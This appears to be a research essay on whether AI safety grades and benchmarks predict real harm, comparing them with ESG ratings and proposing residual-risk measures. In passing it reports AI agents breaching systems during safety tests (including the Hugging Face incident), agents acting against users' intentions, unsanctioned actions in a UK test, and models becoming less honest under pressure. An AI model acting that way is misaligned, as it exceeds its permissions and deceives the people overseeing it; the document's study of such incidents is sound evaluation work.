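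The Minab strike would be the most serious case if investigators confirmed that Claude was involved. The Future of Life Institute puts the death toll at 175 to 180 and cites Washington Post reporting that Claude may have been involved as part of a military targeting system. By June, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military's investigation was still open. Even if Claude's involvement were confirmed, it would be unclear how much the model contributed, because Anthropic's chief executive says a human made the final decision.

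At the other end of the ranking, the only incident listed for Mistral is one in which it was the victim.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

**recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share detected and reported**

Suppose that people use company A's models a billion times and 40 serious incidents follow, of which the public learns of 20. People use company B's models 50 million times, 10 incidents follow, and the public learns of one. A's record looks twenty times worse, but B's models are five times as dangerous per use. (The numbers are invented.)

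*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that an index of usage was rising substantially faster than an index of incidents, which would mean that incidents per use were falling. That finding rests on three years of data, and the incident index mixes real harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked. Still, it shows how the number of incidents can rise while a product gets safer.

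Capability affects the middle term. A model that can't break into a well-defended system won't cause that kind of incident, however careless its developer is. A more capable model can cause worse incidents even with better safeguards, and the companies at the top of the index build some of the most capable models.

Differences in detection may distort the comparison most. On 20 July, Anthropic knew of no breaches by Claude. It found some because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its test records, and neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. A developer that has never done such a review would also report zero breaches. The espionage campaign in the table is on Anthropic's record because Anthropic detected it and published a report.

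Some companies also do too little testing to have this kind of accident. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all got an F in Risk Assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing to assess. A company that doesn't run cybersecurity tests can't have a breach during one, but its customers may later discover what the tests would have shown.

The same bias affects outside investigations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions. METR began the collection for a study in which it had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). These four companies score highest in the index, and by granting access they gave METR more chances to find problems.

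Lastly, nine companies are too few for a reliable comparison. Statisticians measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. With nine items, they would usually want a value beyond about 0.7 in either direction before ruling out chance. Even a result that strong couldn't show whether grades, capability or openness was responsible, because the three tend to go together in this group.

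All three distortions make the top companies look worse, and nobody knows how much a proper correction would change the record. We therefore can't tell from it whether good practices prevent incidents. Anthropic's might have prevented many that we will never hear about. The record does show that a company can rank first on practices and still have serious incidents, some of them during the safety tests that contribute to its ranking.

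### What a fair test would need

A researcher could take the grades from one edition and count only the incidents that happened afterwards, but existing databases make even this difficult because the date on a record can be later than the incident. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026, but some of them describe older events (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The OECD's partly automated monitor dates its entry on Anthropic's breaches 1 September, although the breaches happened between April and July (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026).

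The researcher would then need a measure of use for each company, such as conversations for a chatbot or hours of work for an agent, and the choice matters a great deal. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. In the UK test, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action, and nearly all of those actions came from an Anthropic model. Different test conditions presumably explain most of that gap, so pooling the two figures would be meaningless.

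Companies would also have to report the same kinds of incidents. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that current counts are severe underestimates, partly because laws in the EU and California set high thresholds for reporting. Without common rules, the result depends on which database a researcher uses. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Reporting rules would also achieve little unless they required companies to look for incidents.

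Each incident needs a severity grade, because otherwise a privacy lapse counts as much as a death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity separately for direct and indirect harm, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats its ratings as a ranking only. A level 4 is worse than a level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding up the levels gives no meaningful total. Human checks of such ratings are at an early stage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares a language model's classifications with those of human reviewers on just 10 incidents.

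METR instead grades how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. The two kinds of grade can differ sharply. Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in the UK test but did no known harm, whereas a model could contribute to a disastrous military strike while doing exactly what its users asked. A fair test should keep the two separate, because they call for different precautions.

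Finally, someone other than the company has to find and investigate the incidents. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, after the Hugging Face breach. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had formed in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

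An outside body could also avoid many of these problems by giving every company's models the same tasks on a regular schedule, in a properly sealed environment. If it ran each task with and without the developer's safeguards, the difference in results would show how much those safeguards achieve. Researchers could then check whether companies with better grades for their safeguards have more effective safeguards.

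## What did ESG ratings show about scores and real-world impact?

Investors have bought ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since the 1980s. Nobody has yet tested whether AI safety grades predict harm, but researchers have tested whether ESG ratings do, because governments publish records of fines and pollution. Marks against a company for past misconduct predicted later misconduct fairly well, but credit for good policies predicted very little. Companies also scored higher when they disclosed more.

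### Risk to the company or effect on the world

An issue has financial materiality if it could affect a company's finances. It has impact materiality if it concerns the company's effect on people or the environment. A flood that might close a chemical plant is financially material. A leak from the plant into a river has impact materiality, and it is financially material too if a large fine or a boycott follows.

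Many ESG ratings concern how ESG issues could materially affect a company's finances. MSCI, one of the largest raters, says one goal of its ratings is to measure a company's "resilience to long-term, industry material" ESG risks (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022, *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*).

An issue can be highly material to society but barely material to a company's finances. In Raghunandan and Rajgopal's data, the median American penalty for breaking labour law was less than $20,000, which is trivial for a large company. The federal workplace safety agency can't impose a larger penalty on the grounds that a violation killed a worker. A rater assessing financial risk could reasonably ignore the death unless a lawsuit or scandal followed.

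Investors buy the same ratings for different reasons. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) describes some who expect responsible companies to earn more, some who don't want to profit from wrongdoing, some who want to express their values, and some who hope to reward good companies and push the others to improve. This last group needs to know how companies affect the world, which a rating of financial risk doesn't measure.

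### Why the raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' 2014 ESG scores for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99, but they measure one fairly clear thing, the chance that a borrower won't repay. Each ESG rater has to decide what counts as good ESG performance.

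Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and estimated how each rater combined its category scores into a total. They could then separate three sources of disagreement:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
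| Scope | One rater counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

Differences in weights explain surprisingly little of the disagreement, even though weights are the most obvious thing to argue about. If all six raters had used the same weights, they would still have disagreed almost as much.

Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect. A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suspect that the way raters organise their work contributes to the effect.

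How much of the raters' disagreement comes from measurement and how much from scope depends on how one sorts the indicators. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, the raters would have nothing in common and all the disagreement would be about scope. A second sorting, based on an accounting standards body's categories, gave similar results to the first, which is somewhat reassuring. AI scorecards also differ in both scope and measurement, but nobody has calculated how much each contributes to their disagreement.

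Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think ESG scores contain a signal, especially about stock returns, despite the disagreement among raters. That is useful to an investor interested in financial materiality, but it doesn't show whether highly rated companies do less harm.

### Whether environmental ratings predicted pollution

Chatterji and colleagues compared KLD's ratings of 588 American companies from 1991 to 2003 with government records of toxic emissions, penalties and spills. KLD, then the most widely studied rater, gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths", such as a pollution prevention programme, and seven "concerns", such as regulatory problems.

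The concerns predicted later trouble. The table shows how outcomes about two years after the rating differed with one additional concern. For emissions, it uses figures that became public about two years after the rating. The last column compares companies with similar past records on that outcome.

| Outcome | With one more concern | With one more concern and a similar past record |
|---|---|---|
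| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.23 instead of 1.06 | 1.15 instead of 1.06 |
| Chance of a major spill | 16.6% instead of 14.0% | 16.1% instead of 14.0% |

The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Even the pollution prevention item had no statistically significant link with lower emissions or fewer penalties. Companies that KLD praised for beneficial products went on to pollute more than others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so the common practice of subtracting total concerns from total strengths hid much of the difference between companies. For example, a company with five of each got the same net score as a company with one of each.

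A company's past emissions predicted its later emissions better than KLD's ratings did. Together with company size and industry, past emissions explained about 83.1% of the variation in later emissions. Replacing past emissions with KLD's 14 items lowered this to about 74.5%, and using both raised it only to 83.2%. An investor who already had the government's emissions figures would have learned almost nothing more about future emissions from the ratings.

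KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. Chatterji and colleagues identified the 32 companies with the highest toxic emissions relative to sales, and KLD had flagged only 53% of them for substantial emissions. It had flagged 81% of the companies that polluted most in total, though.

The study provides limited evidence about strengths. It measured only harms, so it gave companies no credit for developing valuable green products, and it covered only facilities in the United States. Still, a pollution prevention programme ought to reduce measured pollution. Poor ratings may also have been useful, since companies that started with them later improved more than others, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen. Chatterji and colleagues think management quality is very hard to judge from outside, and they advise raters to give much more weight to what companies have done.

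### What ESG funds bought

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the holdings of 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with those of 2,428 ordinary funds that the same asset managers ran in the same years. For each fund, they calculated the share of its money invested in companies that had broken a given kind of law that year. A fund with $10 in violators and $30 in other companies would score 0.25.

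The ESG funds did worse than comparable funds on labour law. They scored about 0.04 higher on a measure where higher is worse and the average fund scored about 0.37. The companies they held broke environmental law about as often as other funds' companies but paid more in environmental fines, and they broke consumer protection law slightly less often.

ESG funds also held more companies that disclosed their emissions, but not companies that emitted less. According to the paper's abstract, the funds' companies had higher emissions per unit of revenue, but the detailed results show this only for indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers. In total tonnes, the companies had higher emissions from these indirect sources and from the energy they bought, but emissions from their own operations were not clearly different.

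The ratings offer a likely explanation. ESG funds held companies with higher scores from both KLD and Asset4, another large rater. When Raghunandan and Rajgopal followed the same companies over time, scores rose when companies disclosed more, and also when they published their direct emissions. Scores didn't fall when companies paid more in federal penalties, or rise when companies emitted less relative to their revenue. A fund manager who relied on the scores could therefore unintentionally buy companies that reported well but behaved badly. Legal scholars who judged ESG funds largely by such ratings have concluded that the funds generally match their labels, which is compatible with Raghunandan and Rajgopal's findings.

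Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds in their sample and found that 22 gave ESG issues as a reason to buy or avoid a stock without mentioning financial consequences. This weakens the objection that the funds may have promised only to buy companies that manage ESG risks to their own finances, rather than responsible companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal accept that the objection may still explain part of the result, since some fund managers may have had only financial risk in mind.

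Large companies may also score higher because they have more staff to supply data. Company size and scores were clearly linked in the Asset4 ratings, and Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023), in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, found that the size bias persisted in the database that replaced them. The link doesn't prove bias by itself, because large companies may have better policies. But Gregory (2024), in *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency*, found that the strength of the link varied between raters and that there was no link in many combinations of rater and industry. This suggests that the link depends at least partly on how each rater works.

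### McDonald's and Tesla

In 2021, Bloomberg Businessweek examined MSCI's ESG rating upgrades of 155 large American companies and found only one case in which MSCI cited an actual cut in emissions. MSCI upgraded McDonald's even though the company's emissions had risen by about 7% in four years. It had left carbon emissions out of the company's rating because it judged that climate change posed neither a risk nor an opportunity for the company's profits.

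MSCI replied that its ratings measure risks to companies, and that it had never claimed otherwise. That is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker one of how funds sold the ratings. MSCI's chief executive conceded to the magazine that ordinary investors didn't understand the distinction between risks to a company and the company's effect on the world.

In 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped the electric car maker Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index but kept the oil company ExxonMobil. S&P said it compares companies within the same industry group, so it judged Tesla against other carmakers and Exxon against other energy companies. It acknowledged that Tesla's cars help to replace petrol ones, but cited claims of racial discrimination and poor conditions at a Tesla factory, and the company's handling of an investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance system. Tesla returned to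 the index the following year.

S&P and Musk were mostly answering different questions. A company can treat its workers badly and still make a product that cuts emissions, just as a frontier developer can test its models carefully and still speed up an AI race. Comparing companies within an industry widens the gap between scores and impact because it ignores whether the industry itself does harm, so an oil company can rank first among its peers while still selling oil.

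### Where green money went

ESG funds can also exclude companies whose work might help. The economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Quoc Nguyen found that American energy companies produce many of the country's important green patents, although these companies tend to have low ESG scores and ESG funds often avoid them. A patent doesn't show that a company will use the technology, and an oil company might prefer not to. But a rating that ignores innovation doesn't help investors find out whether a company will use its patents.

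When investors move money from high-emitting "brown" companies to low-emitting "green" ones, capital becomes cheaper for green companies and more expensive for brown ones. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that this hardly changed green companies' emissions but made brown companies dirtier. Many green companies are insurers or software firms with little pollution to cut. A brown company short of money may keep old equipment running instead of paying for a cleaner replacement.

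Suppose an insurer emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a cement maker emits 250,000. If the insurer cuts its emissions to zero, that saves as much as a cut of 0.4% at the cement maker. If investors' withdrawal raises the cement maker's emissions by 1%, the world is worse off by 1,500 tonnes, although every investor involved now holds a cleaner portfolio. (The numbers are invented.)

Hartzmark and Shue's result doesn't mean that investors should give brown companies cheap financing without conditions. An investor could offer it in return for emissions cuts, which would reward a company for reducing its emissions rather than for starting with low ones. The result also depends on how brown companies respond to financial pressure, which a law limiting their emissions would change.

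### Attempts to measure the effect itself

The simplest fix is to count emissions, which accountants divide into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a factory's furnaces. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam and other energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those from suppliers' factories, employees' business travel and customers' use of the product. Most of an oil company's emissions are in Scope 3, because its customers burn the oil.

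The emissions counts are less reliable than they look. Trucost, the data company that Raghunandan and Rajgopal used, found that only 20% of the companies in its North American database disclosed their emissions, so it estimated the rest. Scope 3 emissions are especially hard to count because they require data from other companies, and one company's Scope 3 emissions are another's Scope 1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission left Scope 3 out of the climate disclosure rule it adopted in 2024, then stopped defending the rule in court in 2025.

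Total emissions also grow with a company's size, so raters and investors often use intensity instead:

**emissions intensity = emissions ÷ revenue**

Emissions intensity, the amount a company emits per dollar of sales, allows comparison between large and small companies, but it can improve while the harm gets worse. If a steelmaker doubles its sales and cuts its intensity by 20%, its total emissions rise by 60%. It can also lower its intensity just by raising its prices. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a rating needs both figures.

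Neither figure gives a company credit for helping others to pollute less, as Tesla's supporters wanted. For that, companies have turned to avoided emissions:

**avoided emissions = emissions without the product − emissions with it**

This is a counterfactual measure, like net effect on risk with the sign reversed, and it is just as sensitive to what one assumes about the world without the product. Suppose a company sells 100,000 electric cars, each responsible for 30 tonnes over its lifetime, and compares them with petrol cars at 60 tonnes. If every buyer would otherwise have bought a petrol car, it has avoided 3 million tonnes. But perhaps only half would have done so, while 30% would have bought a rival's electric car and 20% would have taken the bus, at 5 tonnes each. The total then falls to 1 million tonnes. (These numbers are invented too.)

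Companies choose the comparison used to calculate avoided emissions, so they have an incentive to choose a flattering one. A gas exporter can claim that its gas replaces coal, when some of it may replace wind power. A battery maker and a carmaker can both claim the same avoided emissions. A company can also report its helpful products and leave out the harmful ones, or subtract avoided emissions from its own and call itself carbon neutral. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of large companies, advised companies in 2023 to report avoided emissions separately from their own. This guidance is voluntary, and following it can't establish what a customer would have bought otherwise.

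Impact-weighted accounts put a price on a company's effects, so that accountants can set them beside its profits. A project at Harvard Business School developed the idea, and the International Foundation for Valuing Impacts, a non-profit, has continued the work. If a company emits a million tonnes of carbon and each tonne does $100 of damage, it has imposed a cost of $100 million. At $200 a tonne, the cost doubles and may exceed the company's profit. The method makes different harms comparable, but somebody has to choose the prices, and pricing an injury or a lost species is much harder than pricing carbon. Few companies have to publish such accounts.

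The European Union has instead regulated the raters. Since July 2026, its rules have required ESG raters to obtain authorisation, manage conflicts of interest and explain their methods, including whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effects on the world or both. That should make misunderstandings like the one over MSCI's upgrades less likely. But the rules don't specify how to measure anything, and measurement was the largest source of disagreement in Berg and colleagues' study. The omission is partly deliberate. Berg, Jay and their co-authors also oppose standard ratings, because these would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate.

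### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both ESG and AI safety, disclosure is easier to score than effect. About half of the Future of Life Institute's indicators mainly concern documents, promises or disclosures, and many of these resemble KLD's strengths, such as a good framework or a whistleblowing policy. Only the indicator on safety incidents closely resembles KLD's concerns, which were the only part of the ratings that predicted anything. Good frameworks may still prevent harm, but the ESG record gives no reason to assume that they do.

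The halo effect in ESG ratings could also affect AI safety grades. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's research might grade its governance more generously, and outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But human reviewers also have an advantage, because they can mark down a company whose long safety document contains nothing useful, while an indicator that records only whether the document exists would give full credit.

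The institute assesses harm to the public rather than financial risk, which is MSCI's focus. It publishes its index for free, so neither investors nor the graded companies pay for a grade. ESG raters get their money from the investors who use their ratings, which gives them a reason to measure what investors will pay for, and most credit raters get theirs from the companies they rate. The institute does have some connection to the industry, since Musk, who founded xAI, gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015. This may have created a bias, but the reviewers still gave xAI an F in 2026.

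The comparison with ESG ratings is limited because AI risk is harder to measure than emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever company emits it, and companies emit carbon dioxide every year, so researchers can keep checking their ratings against new data. Chatterji and colleagues had 3,831 yearly observations of companies. An AI catastrophe of the kind the institute worries about has never happened, and informed people disagree about whether its probability is one in ten or close to zero. A company's contribution to that probability also depends on how its rivals respond, so researchers can't add up companies' contributions as they can Scope 1 emissions.

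Rating a frontier developer's net effect is therefore closest to estimating avoided emissions, since both depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A carmaker knows roughly how much a petrol car emits, and researchers can ask its customers what they would have bought instead. For AI, the size of the harm is as uncertain as what would have happened without the developer.

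## Should a company's score depend on how capable and widely used its models are?

A safeguard that is ample for a weak model with a few thousand users may be far too little for a powerful one that millions of people use. A rater could allow for this by judging a company's safeguards against the danger they have to contain. That means estimating its residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards have done their work:

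**residual risk = hazard × exposure × (1 − share of harm prevented)**

Hazard is the harm the models would do per unit of use without any safeguards, and exposure is the amount of use. The formula adapts one from general risk analysis, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The paper applies it to leaks from a chemical plant. The owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building the plant far from where people live, and the vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The paper uses the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. Treating it as real multiplication is a simplification that works better for common harms than for catastrophes.

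The table compares two invented companies.

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 10 | 3 |
| Exposure | 10 | 2 |
| Share of harm prevented | 90% | 50% |
| Residual risk | 10 | 3 |
| Residual risk per unit of use | 1 | 1.5 |

P has better practices than Q but more than three times the residual risk. Without safeguards, P's models would do 100 units of harm, so P would have to prevent 97% of it to match Q's 3 units. Per unit of use, however, P is the safer company.

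### What each comparison is good for

The figure per unit of use is the one a customer needs. If half of P's customers took the same work to Q, P's residual risk would fall from 10 to 5, but Q's would rise from 3 to 10.5, raising their combined total from 13 to 15.5. But the figure per unit of use, like carbon intensity, can improve while the total gets worse.

The total matters more to a regulator. Preventing one more percentage point of the harm removes one unit of risk at P but only 0.06 units at Q. An inspector with a free week should therefore spend it at P, even though P is already more careful. There is also a good case for holding P to a stricter standard.

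Neither figure is the company's net effect on risk, because neither counts what rivals do in response.

A rater would do better to keep grading practices on a fixed standard and publish an estimate of residual risk next to the grade. If the grade also depended on how capable and widely used a company's models are, P's grade could drop from a B to a D because its product had become popular, and a reader couldn't tell whether its testing had got worse.

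### How existing schemes treat capability

The Future of Life Institute chooses which companies to grade partly by how capable their models are, but it grades them all on the same scales. A developer of weak models can therefore get an F for not testing them for dangerous abilities, just as a leading developer would. That is defensible, since nobody can be sure a model is harmless until someone has tested it. But a company whose models become more dangerous doesn't have to do more to get the same grade, unless a reviewer decides it should.

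Safety frameworks come closer to the idea of residual risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds, which trigger new precautions, among the elements that twelve companies' frameworks share. In the complete version that Stelling and colleagues describe, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and models how the harm could come about to show that meeting the standard keeps residual risk below the limit. It also adds a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. In practice, many thresholds fall well short of this because their wording is vague.

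In the example, if P accepted at most 3 units of risk, it would have to prevent 97% of the harm. If its next model doubled the hazard, it would have to prevent 98.5%, so the share of harm that gets past its safeguards would have to halve. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar principle, the "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance together with capability. But its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

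Legislators use cruder measures. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. An American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, but President Trump later revoked it. California's SB 53 also uses a 10²⁶ threshold, but places its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can fine these developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

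Training compute is a poor measure of residual risk. It leaves out safeguards and use, and better training methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. The EU law partly allows for this, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other factors, including benchmark results and the number of users. A rough measure also does less damage in a law than in a score, because in the law it determines which companies must follow the rules, and a company just over the threshold can still comply.

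*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that thresholds of this kind specify what developers must do as capability rises but provide little guidance on who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same thresholds to sort models into tiers of access.

### Ratings that already include capability

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, calculates a Risk Index from models' capability and safety scores in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* covers 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025. The highest index on record rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Yet the index stayed low in all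 four areas for the GPT and Claude families, so such a rating doesn't automatically put the developers of strong models at the bottom.

The Systemic Risk Index from EuroSafeAI lets readers decide how much capability should count. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe how it works. They ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, after rewording each item and also building it into a simulated work setting, so that a model couldn't pass by remembering the original. This gives each model a safety score *s* out of 100. The dashboard combines it with the model's capability *c*, taken from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

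**score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w**

The reader sets *w* with a slider. At 0 only safety counts, and at 1 only capability counts, with the least capable model ranked first. Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 and 20. At *w* = 0 the first model ranks higher, with 80 points to the second's 60. At *w* = 0.5 it ranks lower, with about 57 points to 69. The order changes at roughly *w* = 0.29, and testing cannot show whether the right value of *w* is above or below that.

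The slider makes this explicit, but it can make the score's limits harder to understand. Of 21 surveyed people who had tried the dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the displayed score means, but only 10 reported understanding what it doesn't represent.

The residual-risk formula has no slider for setting how much the hazard counts, because the size of the hazard determines that. This is an advantage only if someone can measure hazard in units that make sense to multiply. The EuroSafeAI index also leaves out exposure, and it rates models' behaviour rather than companies' conduct. In Emmerson and colleagues' overview, xAI comes third of nine with a C+, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranked it seventh with an F.

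### When capability raises a safety score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety scores were correlated with capability, which makes it harder to adjust for capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their capability ranking and reported the correlations as percentages.

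| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −67% |
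| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability at 80% measured little besides capability. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

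How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend on how the test is scored. One test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy under one common formula and 20.1% under another. The first formula also rewards correct answers, so it largely measured accuracy. Similarly, the two halves of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, had correlations with capability of 77% and −37%. BBQ is part of Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which the Future of Life Institute uses.

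Capability already raises a model's safety score on benchmarks like TruthfulQA, so subtracting points for it may correct the score. But it lowers the score on WMDP, where subtracting more points would count the hazard twice. A rater who wants to subtract points for capability would therefore have to sort the benchmarks first, and separate those that measure what a model *could* do from those that measure whether its safeguards hold.

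The 2024 models are out of date, but later work has found the same mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

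Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of the 21 models with valid results. The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company's standing could depend on which benchmark the rater picked.

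The study also shows that small samples can mislead. Results from seven models suggested a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

### Putting a number on hazard

A general measure of capability is a poor measure of hazard. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The index ranks models by capability, but its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Astra's 11% higher score therefore doesn't mean it is 11% more hazardous, and multiplying the score by the number of users would give a meaningless result. The index also mixes dangerous skills with harmless ones.

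METR's time horizon at least has natural units. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But a model with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with an eight-hour horizon. The measure also can't reliably distinguish between the strongest models, for which a hazard score would matter most. In May 2026, METR described results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

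Developers' own danger levels are closer to what we want, because they concern specific harms. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. However, each company writes its own levels and decides whether its models have reached them. There is also no agreed measure of how much more dangerous each level is than the one below, so nobody can tell whether "Critical" should count for twice as much or a hundred times as much.

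Raters could use the levels to set requirements instead of multiplying by them. A company whose model has reached a given level would need safeguards that an outside tester judges adequate for that level. This would not produce a single score, but it would keep the main idea of the proposal and avoid false precision.

### Putting a number on exposure

Someone who asks for a recipe adds as much to a user count as someone who leaves 50 agents running overnight. Hours of agent activity or the amount of text processed would be better measures of use, but companies don't publish these in a common form.

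Revenue is easier to find, but it leaves out free use, rises when a company raises its prices, and is almost useless for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. By revenue alone, the two companies would have nearly equal exposure.

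A company's internal use of its models also creates exposure. A formula based on customers would have given zero exposure to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, and would also miss Anthropic's internal agents. A rater needs to count internal use separately, and perhaps give it more weight, because a developer's own agents may have access to its research systems and to models with fewer safeguards.

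A company can also control exposure. Anthropic at first released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could be dangerous if misused, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In the formula, the model then had a high hazard but a low exposure. A practice grade might credit the restricted release as one good policy among many, whereas an estimate of residual risk would be much lower because of it.

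### Where the formula runs into trouble

A model can be very dangerous in one respect and harmless in another, so one number can't describe its hazard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks. The natural approach is to calculate residual risk separately for each danger and publish all the results. EuroSafeAI does something similar, and scores differ a good deal within companies. xAI, for example, scores 71 on cyber offence and 41 on harmful manipulation. Combining the dangers into one score would require deciding, for example, how many frauds are as bad as one pandemic. Few benchmarks weight failures by severity even within a single danger.

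For catastrophes, the multiplication is misleading. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and 100 people try independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts. Averages hide this kind of failure. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response to each item, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. For the gravest dangers, a rater should therefore estimate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, rather than the share that fail.

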